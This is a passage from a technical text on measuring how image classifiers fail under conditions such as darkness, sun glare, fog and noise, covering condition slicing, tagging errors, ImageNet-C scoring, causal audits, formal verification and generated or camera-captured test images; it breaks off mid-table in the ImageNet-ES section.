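Padusinski and colleagues tried the scheme on three driving scenarios, using programs that detect objects or label regions rather than whole-image classifiers. In one scenario, meant to test the response to a pedestrian, the detector repeatedly mistook a speed-limit marking painted on the road for a car, and the vehicle stopped. An entry for surface patterns could have caught this error, which a breakdown by weather would have missed. The three hand-labelled scenarios show that the scheme can describe such failures, but they give little evidence of how often it would find them. The researchers think manual labelling at this level of detail is impractical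 for large collections of driving data.

### How fine should the conditions be, and how likely are they?

A condition is too broad if it mixes images with very different error rates. In the road scenes, the classifier misclassified 90 of the 500 images in direct sunlight, or 18%. Suppose 60 of those errors were in the 150 images with the sun inside the frame, and 30 were in the other 350. The error rates would then be 40% and 9%, both far from the 18% average.

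*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) says that testers should keep dividing a class until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples within it. Wiesbrock admits that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the classes as fine as possible. The number of test images limits how fine they can be. Five sun positions, four levels of visibility and four levels of rain make 80 slices. Detecting a rise in error from 3% to 6% takes about 340 images per slice, or about 27,000 in total. A reasonable compromise is to record each image's conditions in fine detail, but divide a slice only where optics or the errors suggest that the failure rate differs within it.

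Wiesbrock also attaches a probability to each combination of conditions, because a list of permitted conditions does not reveal how often each one occurs. The road test set has 80% clear daylight, 12% overcast, 5% direct sunlight and 3% darkness, which gives an overall error rate of 4.5%. Suppose the classifier will work through a northern winter with 50% clear daylight, 20% overcast, 10% direct sunlight and 20% darkness. Weighting the same four error rates by these shares gives:

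50% × 3% + 20% × 3.75% + 10% × 18% + 20% × 25% = 9.05%

This calculation requires no new photographs, but the result is less precise. The 95% interval widens from about ±0.4 to ±1.1 percentage points, mostly because 300 dark images now carry a fifth of the weight. The method also requires test images from every condition that will occur in use.

The probabilities of separate conditions can't simply be multiplied, because the conditions can be linked. Fog, for example, is more likely in the morning and evening, when the sun is low. If there is fog in 4% of daylight hours and low sun in 20%, multiplying gives 0.8% for both together, but if half the fog comes with a low sun, the correct figure is 2%. In Wiesbrock's method, the tester enters how often each condition occurs on its own, which weather services publish, and describes the links separately. A link can be a strict rule, such as no snow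 in warm weather, or a tendency, such as higher temperatures around midday. An algorithm then finds a joint distribution that keeps the separate frequencies and follows the links as closely as possible. His worked example shows how to build such a model for conditions along a railway, but the benefit for a particular classifier remains to be measured.

An average weighted by real frequencies can still hide a serious weakness. Wiesbrock imagines a system that may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally large, the average miss rate is about at the limit. He proposes setting a separate requirement for each group. The same approach works for low sun. The tester collects enough images taken in that condition and lets the weather and traffic vary as they normally do at that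 hour.

### Capture records

Many cameras store the time, the exposure settings and sometimes the location with each photograph. Time and place are enough to calculate the height of the sun:

sin(altitude) = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos *H*

Here φ is the latitude, δ is the sun's angle north or south of the equator on that date, and *H* is 15° for every hour before or after solar noon. In London (φ = 51.5°) at the March equinox (δ = 0), five hours after solar noon, the sun is about 9° above the horizon and 12° south of due west. If a camera faces west with a 60° field of view, the sun is probably in the frame. But the record does not show whether a cloud or a building blocked it, and the calculated position will be wrong if the clock was set to the wrong time zone.

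The exposure settings help to tell a dark scene from a dark picture. With *N* for the f-number, *t* for the exposure time, *S* for the ISO setting and *P* for the mean pixel value (after undoing the compression of brightness in the file), the brightness of the scene is roughly proportional to:

*P* × *N*² / (*t* × *S*)

Two pictures with the same mean pixel value can show scenes of very different brightness, and the camera settings give an estimate of the difference. If both were taken at f/2, one at 1/1,000 of a second and ISO 100 and the other at 1/30 of a second and ISO 1,600, the first scene was about 530 times as bright as the second. The estimate is rougher for the many phones that combine several exposures or brighten shadows afterwards.

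Most image collections do not include these records, as Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) note in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. For their study, they had to use the photo-sharing site Flickr to gather 356,459 photographs with records. Editing and uploading often remove the records, so a team that collects its own test images should save the original files.

### Pixel measurements

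A program can measure mean brightness, contrast or the share of clipped pixels in any image, and will give the same answer each time. These measurements describe the picture, however, and several different scenes can produce the same values. A low mean brightness could have any of these causes:

| Cause | Exposure record | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dark scene | Long exposure, high ISO | Sun below the horizon, or an unlit interior |
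| Bright scene, too little exposure | Short exposure, low ISO | Sun above the horizon, detail only in the brightest areas |
| Black object filling the frame | Settings normal for daylight | Bright surroundings at the edges |

A brightness threshold can also leave night images out of the night slice, because a street photographed at night with a long enough exposure can have the same mean brightness as one in daylight. Auto exposure makes brightness an even less reliable sign of the lighting, because it brightens a close-up of a black car and darkens a snowy field.

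Clipped pixels are an ambiguous sign of direct sunlight. The sun is only about half a degree wide, so it spans about two pixels in an image 224 pixels across with a 60° field of view. Haze around the sun may create a larger clipped area, but so may a white van or an overcast sky. A more useful measurement is the percentage of pixels that are clipped within the object the classifier has to recognise. Testers should measure this on the full-size image, because shrinking the image averages clipped pixels with their neighbours.

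Even a program that uses every pixel of an image may be unable to determine the weather in it. In *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization*, Halin, Piérard and colleagues (2024) show two nearly identical images from a driving simulator that have very different weather settings. Averaging the two settings produces a third image that looks unlike either of them. They trained networks on up to 500,000 simulated images to estimate a probability distribution over six quantities, including cloud, fog, rain and the height of the sun, rather than predict a single answer. When they fed weather drawn from these distributions back into the simulator, most of the resulting images looked very similar to the original, which confirms that different weather settings can produce similar images.

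Probabilities could also serve as labels. An image with a 70% chance of fog would count as 0.7 of an image in the fog slice, and an error on it as 0.7 of an error. This only works if the probabilities are accurate, and all nine models that Halin and colleagues tested were overconfident. The ranges they predicted as most probable contained the true weather less often than their probabilities implied.

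### Human annotation and ImageNet-X

People can recognise conditions that are hard to compute, such as a hand covering part of an object. The largest of the labelling projects described here is ImageNet-X, for which Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had people label all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and 12,000 of its training images. Each annotator saw one image beside three typical images of the same class, and ticked whichever of 16 factors made it different. The factors were:

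- pose, partial view, smaller, larger
- blocked by another object, blocked by a person, multiple objects
- brighter, darker, background
- colour, shape, texture, pattern
- image style (a sketch, for example) and subcategory (such as a breed of dog)

The annotators also described the main difference in their own words. The typical images were those that a network called ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest confidence.

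This procedure makes every label relative to the three typical pictures of the class, so the same lighting could count as "darker" for a beach wagon and ordinary for a lampshade. The labels also cannot be converted into a light level or an exposure. One person labelled each image, except for a subset that several people reviewed as a quality check, so users of the data cannot tell which labels a second annotator would dispute.

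Annotators ticked pose for 39,862 of the validation images and background for 35,467, because hardly any two photographs have the same pose or background. To find the main difference, the researchers used a language model's embeddings to compare each written description with the names of the ticked factors, and kept the closest match. "Darker" was the main factor in only 123 validation images and "brighter" in 45.

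They then measured more than 2,200 models by the error ratio, with the error rate on all the images as the reference. One Vision Transformer, a common type of network, had an overall accuracy of 84%. Its error ratios for texture, blocked objects and subcategory were between 2.02 and 2.11, so it misclassified about a third of those images. The pattern was similar across kinds of network and training methods. In a comparison of 209 models, those with similar overall accuracy also had similar accuracy on each factor. Most did badly on subcategory, texture, shape, blocked objects and scenes with several objects, and did well on pose, background, colour and both lighting factors. Training on more data raised accuracy across the factors, while training methods designed to improve robustness made no significant difference. (Varying the colours of training images did help with brightness, but at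 the cost of more errors on unusual poses.)

The lighting result is much less certain than one might expect from the number of models tested. If a model with a 16% overall error rate misclassifies 20 of the 123 darker images, its error rate on them is also 16%, but the 95% interval runs from 11% to 24%, or about 0.7 to 1.5 times the overall rate. If it misclassifies seven of the 45 brighter images, the interval is about 0.5 to 1.8 times the overall rate. Testing another 2,000 models doesn't narrow these intervals much, because every model is tested on the same few images.

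The more detailed results in the paper's appendix also complicate the claim that models cope well with darkness. They include darkness among the weaknesses of both ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer. For the transformer, the error ratio for darker images was between 2.2 and 2.6 in two groups of classes, snakes and household goods. In a third group, labelled "vessel", it was about zero, meaning that the model made no errors on the dark images, but there were probably very few of them. ImageNet-X therefore gives good evidence about common factors such as pose and background, but weak evidence about lighting. It has no category for sun in the lens or for night.

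Wrong class labels could also explain the pattern of errors. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared ImageNet's original labels with later corrections and found that the original labels were least accurate on the same factors on which the best models did poorly. Some apparent failures may therefore be correct answers that the test set marks as wrong. Before comparing conditions, a tester should check the class labels of the failure cases and some robust cases.

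### Tags from vision-language models

A vision-language model can label far more images than people can. One method embeds the image and several phrases, such as "a street at night" and "a street in direct sunlight", and chooses the phrase whose embedding is closest to the image's. Another is to ask the model a question about the image. These labels can cover conditions that have no simple measurement, such as wet roads or partial shade under trees. Some programs search the labels for unexpected groups of failures.

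The model works from the same pixels as the classifier, so it may struggle with the same images. In the *DarkQA* tests, one vision-language model answered "black" to most questions about colour in the darkest pictures. Such a model might still recognise that a picture is dark, but it could easily miss a wet road or a dirty lens. Its stated confidence is an unreliable guide to these mistakes, as Qwen2-VL's results on the darkened food photographs showed.

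A tagging model's accuracy on well-lit pictures is weak evidence of its accuracy in difficult conditions. To check the tags directly, testers can take random samples of the images that the model tagged as dark and of those it did not, and have people label both without seeing the tags or the classifier's answers. For conditions such as night, the time and place of capture provide a further check that does not depend on the picture.

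### Traces of the camera

A model's image encoder turns an image into an embedding. Ideally, two photographs of the same scene would get almost the same embedding whichever camera took them. Ramos and colleagues tested 47 encoders and found that the embeddings from many of them also contain information about how the image was taken and processed. They trained a linear classifier to predict these details from the embeddings. With encoders from vision-language models, it could identify the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing with more than 80% accuracy on ImageNet. Random guessing would be right 17% of the time for compression and 33% for the other two.

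Camera settings are harder to study because photographers choose them to suit the subject. Photos taken with a long lens, for example, are often of birds. To prevent the subject from revealing the settings, the researchers covered the central 95% of each image and used images from different photographers for training and testing. Using the encoders, they could still identify the camera's manufacturer, aperture, exposure and ISO more often than chance. Accuracy in identifying the manufacturer from nine brands was above 20% with every vision-language encoder and above 30% with some, compared with 11% for guessing.

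These traces can affect what a system recognises. The team photographed 730 objects or scenes with both a modern smartphone and an older digital camera, then tested how often each encoder could match a picture to its counterpart from the other camera. Some encoders found the match almost every time when the wrong pictures came from a different type of camera than the query. The success rate of one of these encoders fell below 85% when the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the query, because it rated pictures from the same type of camera as more alike.

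In another experiment, the researchers identified the class of an image from its nearest neighbours among labelled images. Accuracy changed considerably when only the correct class, or only the wrong ones, shared the test image's compression level. This arrangement is artificial, and when they assigned compression levels at random, accuracy was usually only slightly lower than with uniform compression. Self-supervised encoders, which are trained without labels on heavily altered versions of each image, were the least affected. Ramos and colleagues suspect that these alterations explain the difference, and retraining a vision-language model with such alterations reduced the traces.

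The camera is therefore a possible confounder in an error breakdown. If one phone took most of the night photographs and another took most of the daytime ones, a classifier's errors at night may be partly due to the phone. A tagging model built on such an encoder might even separate night from day by detecting which phone was used. Testers should record the camera model and file compression as well as the lighting, and try to use each camera in every condition.

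### How wrong labels change the measured gap

In the road scenes, the classifier misclassifies 25% of the 300 dark images and 3% of the 8,000 clear daylight images, a gap of 22 percentage points. Suppose a tagging program recognises 80% of the dark images, and wrongly tags 2% of the daylight images as dark. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the classifier's errors, the expected results are:

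| Tag | Truly dark | Truly daylight | Expected errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 240 | 160 | 60 + 4.8 = 64.8 | 16.2% |
| Daylight | 60 | 7,840 | 15 + 235.2 = 250.2 | 3.2% |

The measured gap is 13 points instead of 22, and the error ratio falls from 8.3 to 5.1. In general:

measured gap = true gap × (*a* + *b* − 1)

where *a* is the share of images tagged dark that really are dark, and *b* is the share tagged daylight that really are daylight. Here *a* = 60% and *b* = 99.2%, so the measured gap is 59% of the true one.

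Most of the loss comes from the 160 daylight images wrongly tagged as dark. They are only 2% of the daylight images but 40% of the images tagged as dark. If the program found every dark image but still mislabelled 2% of the daylight ones, the gap would rise only to 14.3 points. If it mislabelled only 0.2% of the daylight images but still missed a fifth of the dark ones, the gap would rise to 20.5 points. For a rare condition, it is therefore usually better to accept only confident tags, even though some relevant images will be missed.

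A tester can correct the measured gap by dividing it by (*a* + *b* − 1), using estimates of *a* and *b* from the hand-checked samples. The correction fails when the tagging mistakes are related to the classifier's errors. Suppose the 160 mislabelled daylight pictures are unusually murky and the classifier gets 20% of them wrong, while the 60 missed night scenes are well lit and it gets only 5% of them wrong. The measured gap is then 23 points, slightly more than the true gap, and the correction would raise it to 39. To detect this, the people who check the tags need to label failure cases and robust cases separately and compare how often the tags are wrong in each.

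## Can a condition be tested by editing or generating images?

A program can darken a photograph or add fog to it without changing the object, its position or the background. This gives the tester a matched pair of images without a second photograph, which is useful when the scene is hard to repeat, as with a running pedestrian. However, the test only shows how the classifier handles the edit, which may be a poor imitation of the real condition.

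A neural network can also generate new pictures, such as an orange minivan in a snowy forest. Testers can then use scenes that nobody has photographed, but the pictures usually differ in more than the condition being tested, and the network may not produce what the testers asked for.

### ImageNet-C

The best-known collection of edited test images is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made it by applying 15 kinds of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet. A corruption is a digital change to an existing image. The 15 kinds fall into four groups:

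- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of every image. Some corruptions vary at random within a level, so each foggy picture has a different pattern of fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on these corruptions, because the results would overstate how well the networks perform on unfamiliar changes.

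None of the benchmark's 15 corruptions simulates sun shining into the lens or a hard shadow across an object. The published code for the brightness corruption only makes pictures brighter, so the benchmark covers darkness indirectly, through noise and low contrast.

To score a classifier on a corruption *c*, testers add up its error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

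CE(*c*) = Σ *E*(*s*, *c*) / Σ *E*<sub>AlexNet</sub>(*s*, *c*)

The division adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% of the original images and had an mCE of 76.7%, so it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on the corrupted ones. Its 15 values ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass.

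These values show how far ResNet-50 improved on AlexNet, which is useful for comparing networks. They do not show which corruption causes ResNet-50 the most errors. A tester looking for weak conditions needs the error rates before the division, or the error ratio with the unedited images as the reference group.

A second score, the relative corruption error, subtracts each network's error rate on the original images before comparing it with AlexNet's. Suppose a classifier's average error rate is 24% on the originals and 50% in fog, and AlexNet's are 44% and 75%. The ordinary corruption error is 50/75 = 67%, but the relative one is (50 − 24)/(75 − 44) = 84%. By this measure ResNet-50 scored 105% on average, slightly worse than AlexNet. It made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because it was more accurate on the originals. A network can also be less accurate than another on the originals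 but do better on corrupted images. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on the originals (25.6%) but had a lower mCE (73.4%).

### An average hides the weak corruption

An average over 15 corruptions has the same fault as an average over a whole test set. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives separate ImageNet-C results for CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, and for CLIP with TDA, a method that adjusts the model's predictions while it runs. Some of the accuracies are below.

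| Corruption | CLIP | CLIP with TDA |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 55.0% | 56.5% |
| Fog | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| Pixelation | 33.0% | 38.8% |
| Contrast | 17.6% | 16.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 13.0% | 9.6% |
| Average of all 15 | 25.7% | 25.8% |

TDA barely changes average accuracy, but it raises accuracy on pixelated images by almost 6 points and loses about a quarter of the correct answers on noisy ones. A team that works with dim, noisy pictures should probably avoid it.

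The results also depend heavily on the strength of the edit and on the task. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) tested a large version of CLIP on photographs of food. Gaussian noise lowered its accuracy by only 5.4 points, to 86.6%, while a change in brightness lowered it by 3.6 points and a change in contrast by 1.1. These figures don't contradict the table, because the model, pictures and settings all differed.

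Severity levels also aren't comparable across types of image change. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tested nine vision-language models on questions about pictures, severe darkening lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points, while mild glass blur lowered it by 8.1. *SwordBench* (2026) omits level 5 of ImageNet-C because it alters the images too drastically. A statement such as "robust to darkening at level 3" therefore means little by itself. Testers can make it meaningful by giving the strength in physical terms, such as how many times the light was halved.

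### A darkened photograph and a photograph taken in the dark

Dividing every pixel value by 100 darkens an image without changing its shot noise relative to the signal. A photo taken with a hundredth of the light and the same exposure settings would have ten times as much shot noise relative to the signal. Adding simulated sensor noise, as Park and colleagues did with their darkened rooms, brings the edited image closer to a real one, provided the simulation matches the camera.

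Editing also cannot restore information that the original exposure lost. Darkening a sky clipped to white turns it an even grey, whereas a shorter exposure might have shown clouds.

The scene itself would differ too. A darkened picture of a street at noon has no lit headlamps or reflections of shop windows, and it still has midday shadows. Auto exposure might also keep a real night picture at normal brightness but add noise and motion blur, and darkening does not test that case.

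Errors on edited images are still informative. Halving an image's brightness preserves most of the differences between pixels, so if a classifier then starts to fail, the cause is probably not lost information and may well be a lack of dark training images. Success on edited images is weaker evidence, because the real condition may include difficulties that the edit left out.

Testers also need to process the original and altered images in the same way, apart from the change being tested. The ImageNet-C files have light JPEG compression, so a picture with added Gaussian noise also differs from the original in its compression. The fair baseline is the original image after the same resizing and compression.

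### Two corruptions at once

Dai and Berleant (2021), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, prepared 69 test sets from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes. One set was clean, and most of the others had two corruptions, either two kinds of noise or noise and a rotation of up to 60 degrees. They applied each pair in both orders. Three networks that had trained on clean images gave these results:

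| Network | Accuracy on clean set | Mean over 69 sets | Lowest set | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 92.1% | 85.3% | 83.2% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 91.2% | 88.6% | 85.5% | 2.6% |
| VGG-19 | 94.9% | 91.1% | 86.4% | 4.0% |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the 69 accuracies divided by their mean. Dai and Berleant consider a classifier more robust if its mean accuracy is high and this coefficient is low. But the coefficient can mislead. VGG-19 has the highest coefficient, yet its lowest accuracy is above those of the other two classifiers. A version of ResNet-50 trained on images with both kinds of noise was consistent, scoring between 81.7% and 82.2% on every set, but the ordinary ResNet-50 scored higher than that even on its worst set. The lowest accuracy, reported with the name of its set, is more useful for finding weak conditions.

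Edits should follow the order in which their effects occur when a camera takes a picture. Fog and stray light affect the image before it reaches the sensor, noise arises in the sensor, and compression comes last. If a program adds noise before fog, the fog hides part of the noise, which would not happen in a real photograph.

### Causal audits

The number of possible combinations grows quickly, and cameras produce some of them far more often than others. Pictures taken in dim light, for example, can be poorly focused, blurred and noisy at once. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues therefore measure how accuracy depends on the causes of a poor image, such as lighting and ISO, rather than on effects such as blur (*Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, WACV 2026).

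An audit starts with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one factor to another means that the first influences the second. For ordinary photography, the factors are lighting, exposure time, f-number and ISO. All of them affect the image, and some affect one another. The auditors then estimate each factor's average causal effect on accuracy:

ACE(*V*: *v* → *v*′) = E[*M* | do(*V* = *v*′)] − E[*M* | do(*V* = *v*)]

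*M* is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E is the average. The intervention do(*V* = *v*) sets the factor *V* to *v* in every picture, whatever would normally determine it. The other factors vary as they usually do, including any that *V* influences. If *V* is lighting, the camera still raises its ISO in the dark, so the effect of darkness includes the added noise.

Auditors can estimate the effect of an intervention without carrying it out if the graph is right and the relevant factors have been recorded. The graph shows which factors they have to adjust for. If lighting influences ISO in the graph, they adjust for lighting when estimating the effect of ISO, but not for ISO when estimating the effect of lighting. They then train a model μ(*w*, *v*) to predict the probability of a correct answer from the adjustment factors *w* and the value *v* of the factor of interest.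 To estimate the effect of changing that value from *v* to *v*′, they average μ(*w*, *v*′) − μ(*w*, *v*) over all the images.

This is a more general form of standardisation. In the road scenes, object size was the only adjustment factor. Darkness added 22 percentage points to the error rate for small objects and 5.3 for larger ones. The dark and daylight images together contain 1,200 small objects and 7,100 larger ones, so the average effect is (1,200 × 22 + 7,100 × 5.3)/8,300, or about 7.7 points. To handle more factors, Drenkow and colleagues use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

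They tested the method on ImageNet photographs with simulated corruptions. For each of ten random graphs, they chose five corruptions and let the severity of some depend on the severity of others. Because the corruptions were simulated, they could also carry out the interventions and check the estimates against the true effects. The following figures are the true changes in ResNet-50's accuracy, in percentage points, when a corruption goes from absent to its lowest severity. A dash means the graph did not include that corruption.

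| Corruption | Alone | Graph 0 | Graph 1 | Graph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | −29.1 | −7.0 | −12.4 | – |
| Shot noise | −19.0 | −3.6 | – | −13.6 |
| Gaussian noise | −16.7 | – | −5.9 | −4.1 |
| Pixelation | −12.8 | −5.3 | −3.9 | – |
| Gaussian blur | −10.6 | −7.0 | −4.8 | −4.7 |

Every corruption did less harm when combined with others than alone, probably because the other corruptions had already caused some of the errors. The ranking also changed, with shot noise the least harmful of the five corruptions in graph 0 and the most harmful in graph 2. In either case, a table of each corruption's effect alone, such as the one for ImageNet-C, would have been a poor guide to what to fix first.

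For the three networks, the estimates differed from the true effects by 0.8 to 0.9 points on average. That is accurate enough to find a large effect, such as the 27-point loss from low contrast in graph 1, but not to tell whether a half-point effect is real. Removing up to four arrows from the graph raised the average error by only about 0.4 points, and adding false arrows hardly changed it.

These tests were easier than a real audit in two respects. First, each photograph received its corruptions regardless of what it showed, so the object could not be a confounder. In real photographs it can be, because night scenes contain different objects from daytime ones. Second, the researchers knew every factor, even when they removed arrows from the causal graph, whereas real auditors may not know, for example, that the lens was dirty. Drenkow and colleagues used simulated images because they lacked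 public collections with capture records, but ImageNet-ES, which Baek and colleagues photographed under controlled light, does have such records.

They also rendered three-dimensional scenes in which the graph controlled the lighting and the virtual camera's settings, but used these for tasks other than classification. In one task, programs had to separate the objects in a scene. Two programs had nearly the same average score, 57.8 and 57.5, but the change in lighting shifted the first program's score by 12.7 points and the second's by 3.1.

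### Proving that a range of changes is harmless

Testing a picture at ten brightness levels leaves the levels in between untested. Formal verification can cover all of them by proving mathematically that no change within a given range alters the classifier's answer. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) applies it to an Airbus prototype that sorts greyscale 32 by 32 pixel images into aircraft, vehicles, people and scenes without an object. Airbus does not intend to use the prototype in a product. It classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images (85.3%) correctly, and the proofs cover only those 1,145.

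To test brightness, the researchers give the network an extra input *b*, which it adds to every pixel, and restrict *b* to a range such as −0.1 to 0.1, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A program called Marabou then looks for any *b* in the range that would make the network choose another class. Marabou can check the whole range because the network consists of weighted sums and units that replace negative numbers with zero. Once the set of units that output zero is fixed, the whole calculation is linear, so Marabou can divide the problem into linear cases. It either finds an exact brightness change that alters the network's answer or shows that the answer stays the same over the whole range.

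Contrast works similarly. Each pixel *x* becomes μ + *c*(*x* − μ), where μ = 0.2585 is a fixed dark grey and *c* lies within a chosen distance of 1. The shares of images with a complete proof were:

| Largest change | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.2 | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| 0.3 | 92.3% | 88.1% |
| 0.4 | 90.1% | 82.3% |
| 0.5 | 87.3% | 73.3% |

When *c* could vary by up to 0.9, the share for contrast fell to 21%. The brightness figures leave out 48 images whose analysis exceeded the time limit.

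Failures caused by noise were much harder to rule out. When each pixel could change independently by up to 0.05, Marabou proved only 21% of the images safe, found a misclassification for 30%, and was inconclusive for the rest. Also allowing a brightness change of up to 0.5 reduced the share proved safe to 5%. Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. But Marabou searches for the most damaging pattern of noise, whereas a sensor produces random noise, so the classifier may cope better with a noisy camera than these figures suggest.

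The running time limits the method to small networks. This one has about 8,000 units, and a typical brightness question took 45 to 85 seconds for one image and one range. Some types of question involving noise took over half an hour on average. The researchers allowed up to 6.25 hours for a question and 80 hours for an image. They could skip about 60% of the questions because a proof for changes up to 0.3 also covers changes up to 0.2, and an error found within 0.2 is also within 0.3. The noise and brightness tests still took 13,231 runs of Marabou.

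A brightness proof provides little evidence about real darkness, because the formula subtracts the same amount from every pixel and allows values below black. With *b* = −0.5, a pixel of 0.2 becomes −0.3, which no image file can contain, and the differences between pixels stay the same. Less light would shrink those differences and erase those between the darkest pixels. For a single factor such as brightness, running the classifier at a thousand closely spaced levels takes far less computation than a proof and would miss only failures confined to very narrow ranges. Proofs are more useful where factors combine or pixels vary independently, but Marabou takes longest on those cases.

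### Searching a generator for failures

Someone has to write a formula for each of these edits. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2022) uses a generator to make the changes instead. A generator turns a list of numbers into an image, and its latent space is the set of all such lists. In a good generator, changing one number changes one visible property, such as the thickness of a line.

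They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and added blur and noise to half of the images. They then trained a generator called StyleGAN2 and a classifier on the result. The search has three steps:

1. Generate many digits, and calculate for each one how a small change in each number would affect the classifier's score for the correct digit.
2. Average these effects, and rank the numbers by how much they lower the score.
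3. Start from an average digit, and change one of the top-ranked numbers until the score falls to 50%.

The third step produces an image on the border between success and failure, and the series of images leading up to it shows what changed. Of the ten most influential numbers, three added noise, three deformed the digit, three hid part of it and one made it fainter. The deformations and hidden parts are useful to find because nobody had listed them as corruptions. The search can also compare classes, and accuracy fell faster for the digits 3 and 9 than for 0 and 7.

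*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) looks for similar directions among the embeddings of existing images. In one experiment, half of the test images had light noise, and the directions identified the noisy ones more reliably than the classifier's confidence did.

A generator can only vary what its training images contained, so one trained without night photographs will not reveal a weakness at night. It can also change an image so much that a 3 turns into an 8. The classifier is then right to change its answer, and the tester has to look at the images to notice this. The method needs access to the classifier's internal calculations. The evidence for it comes from small pictures of digits, which are much simpler than road scenes.

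### Generating images from a description

Text-to-image models generate images from a written prompt, so testers can name the conditions they want to test. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) used this to test how five ImageNet classifiers recognised minivans. They described the operational design domain by five attributes (viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background) and inserted the values into a fixed sentence. One prompt asked for the rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest.

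The five attributes had 18,720 possible combinations. To reduce the number, the researchers used combinatorial testing, which ensures that every combination of values for any few attributes appears at least once. A small example with three attributes shows the saving:

| Test | Light | Road | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Near |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Far |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Far |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Near |

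These four tests cover every pair of values using half of the eight possible combinations, but they would miss a failure that happens only at night on a wet road with a distant object. Metzen and colleagues covered every combination of three attributes with 1,230 prompts. They generated 16 images for each prompt with the model Stable Diffusion, making 19,680 images instead of almost 300,000. They then ranked the prompts by the classifier's median score for the correct class or for a particular wrong one. The median limits the influence of a few badly drawn images.

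VGG16 labelled 25% of the images of an orange minivan in snow as snowplows, and a Vision Transformer did so for 30% of 1,000 images. The error probably occurs because snowplows are often orange and usually appear in snow, and a rear view hides the plough. The Vision Transformer still recognised the minivan when only one attribute differed from an ordinary scene, so testing one condition at a time would have missed this failure.

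The generator may draw the wrong attribute or object. In a separate test with cars of different types, colours and backgrounds, about 89% of the images matched all three requested attributes, according to CLIP. A wrong attribute puts an image in the wrong slice, and a wrong object can create a false error. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 5% of real minivans, and 10% of the generated pictures show some other vehicle, which the classifier identifies correctly. Those correct answers count as errors because the prompt asked for a minivan, so the measured error rate is 90% × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. Using the median doesn't help if most of the pictures for a prompt show the wrong object.

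Metzen and colleagues checked whether the snowy pictures showed recognisable minivans by giving them to another network, ConvNeXt-B. It labelled only 1% of them as snowplows, so most must have shown recognisable minivans. This check is useful when at least one classifier succeeds, but if all of them fail, it cannot show whether the pictures are bad or just hard to classify. The researchers also note that some conditions are hard to put into words and that a generator may be unable to draw rare groups. Low sun reflecting off a wet road might well be such a case, and a generated picture of it may not follow the optics of a real lens.

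The researchers then selected 16 matching photographs from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images. VGG16 labelled eight of them as snowplows, which confirms that the weakness is real. ConvNeXt-B labelled six as snowplows, or 38%, compared with only 1% of the generated pictures. The photographs were picked by hand rather than at random, and with so few of them the 95% interval for that 38% is wide, from 18% to 61%, but the gap is still too large to ignore. The generated pictures helped find the weakness but made ConvNeXt-B look almost immune to it, so the error rate for a condition should be measured on photographs.

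## What do tests with a real camera and controlled light show?

A real camera produces noise, blur and clipping that edited and generated images can only approximate. In a dark room, testers can also control the camera settings and exactly how much light reaches the target. To get thousands of labelled targets easily, researchers photograph pictures from existing collections, shown on a screen or printed. How they display and frame those pictures can change the measured accuracy more than the light does.

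### ImageNet-ES

Baek and colleagues made ImageNet-ES in a blacked-out room. They showed 2,000 pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, on a 55-inch television and photographed them from a metre away, with two ceiling lamps either on or off. For the test set, they photographed each of 1,000 pictures with every combination of three ISO values (250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter speeds (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 of a second) and three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16), and five more times with auto exposure. They did this under each lighting condition, which produced 64,000 test photographs. The other 1,000 pictures, taken with 64 manual settings, supplied 138,000 more, some of which the team used for training.

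The 27 manual settings cover an enormous range. The brightest combination records about 160,000 times as much as the darkest, so some photographs are almost white and others almost black. These are the results for five of the 11 classifiers:

| Classifier | Original pictures | Auto exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best single setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
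| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
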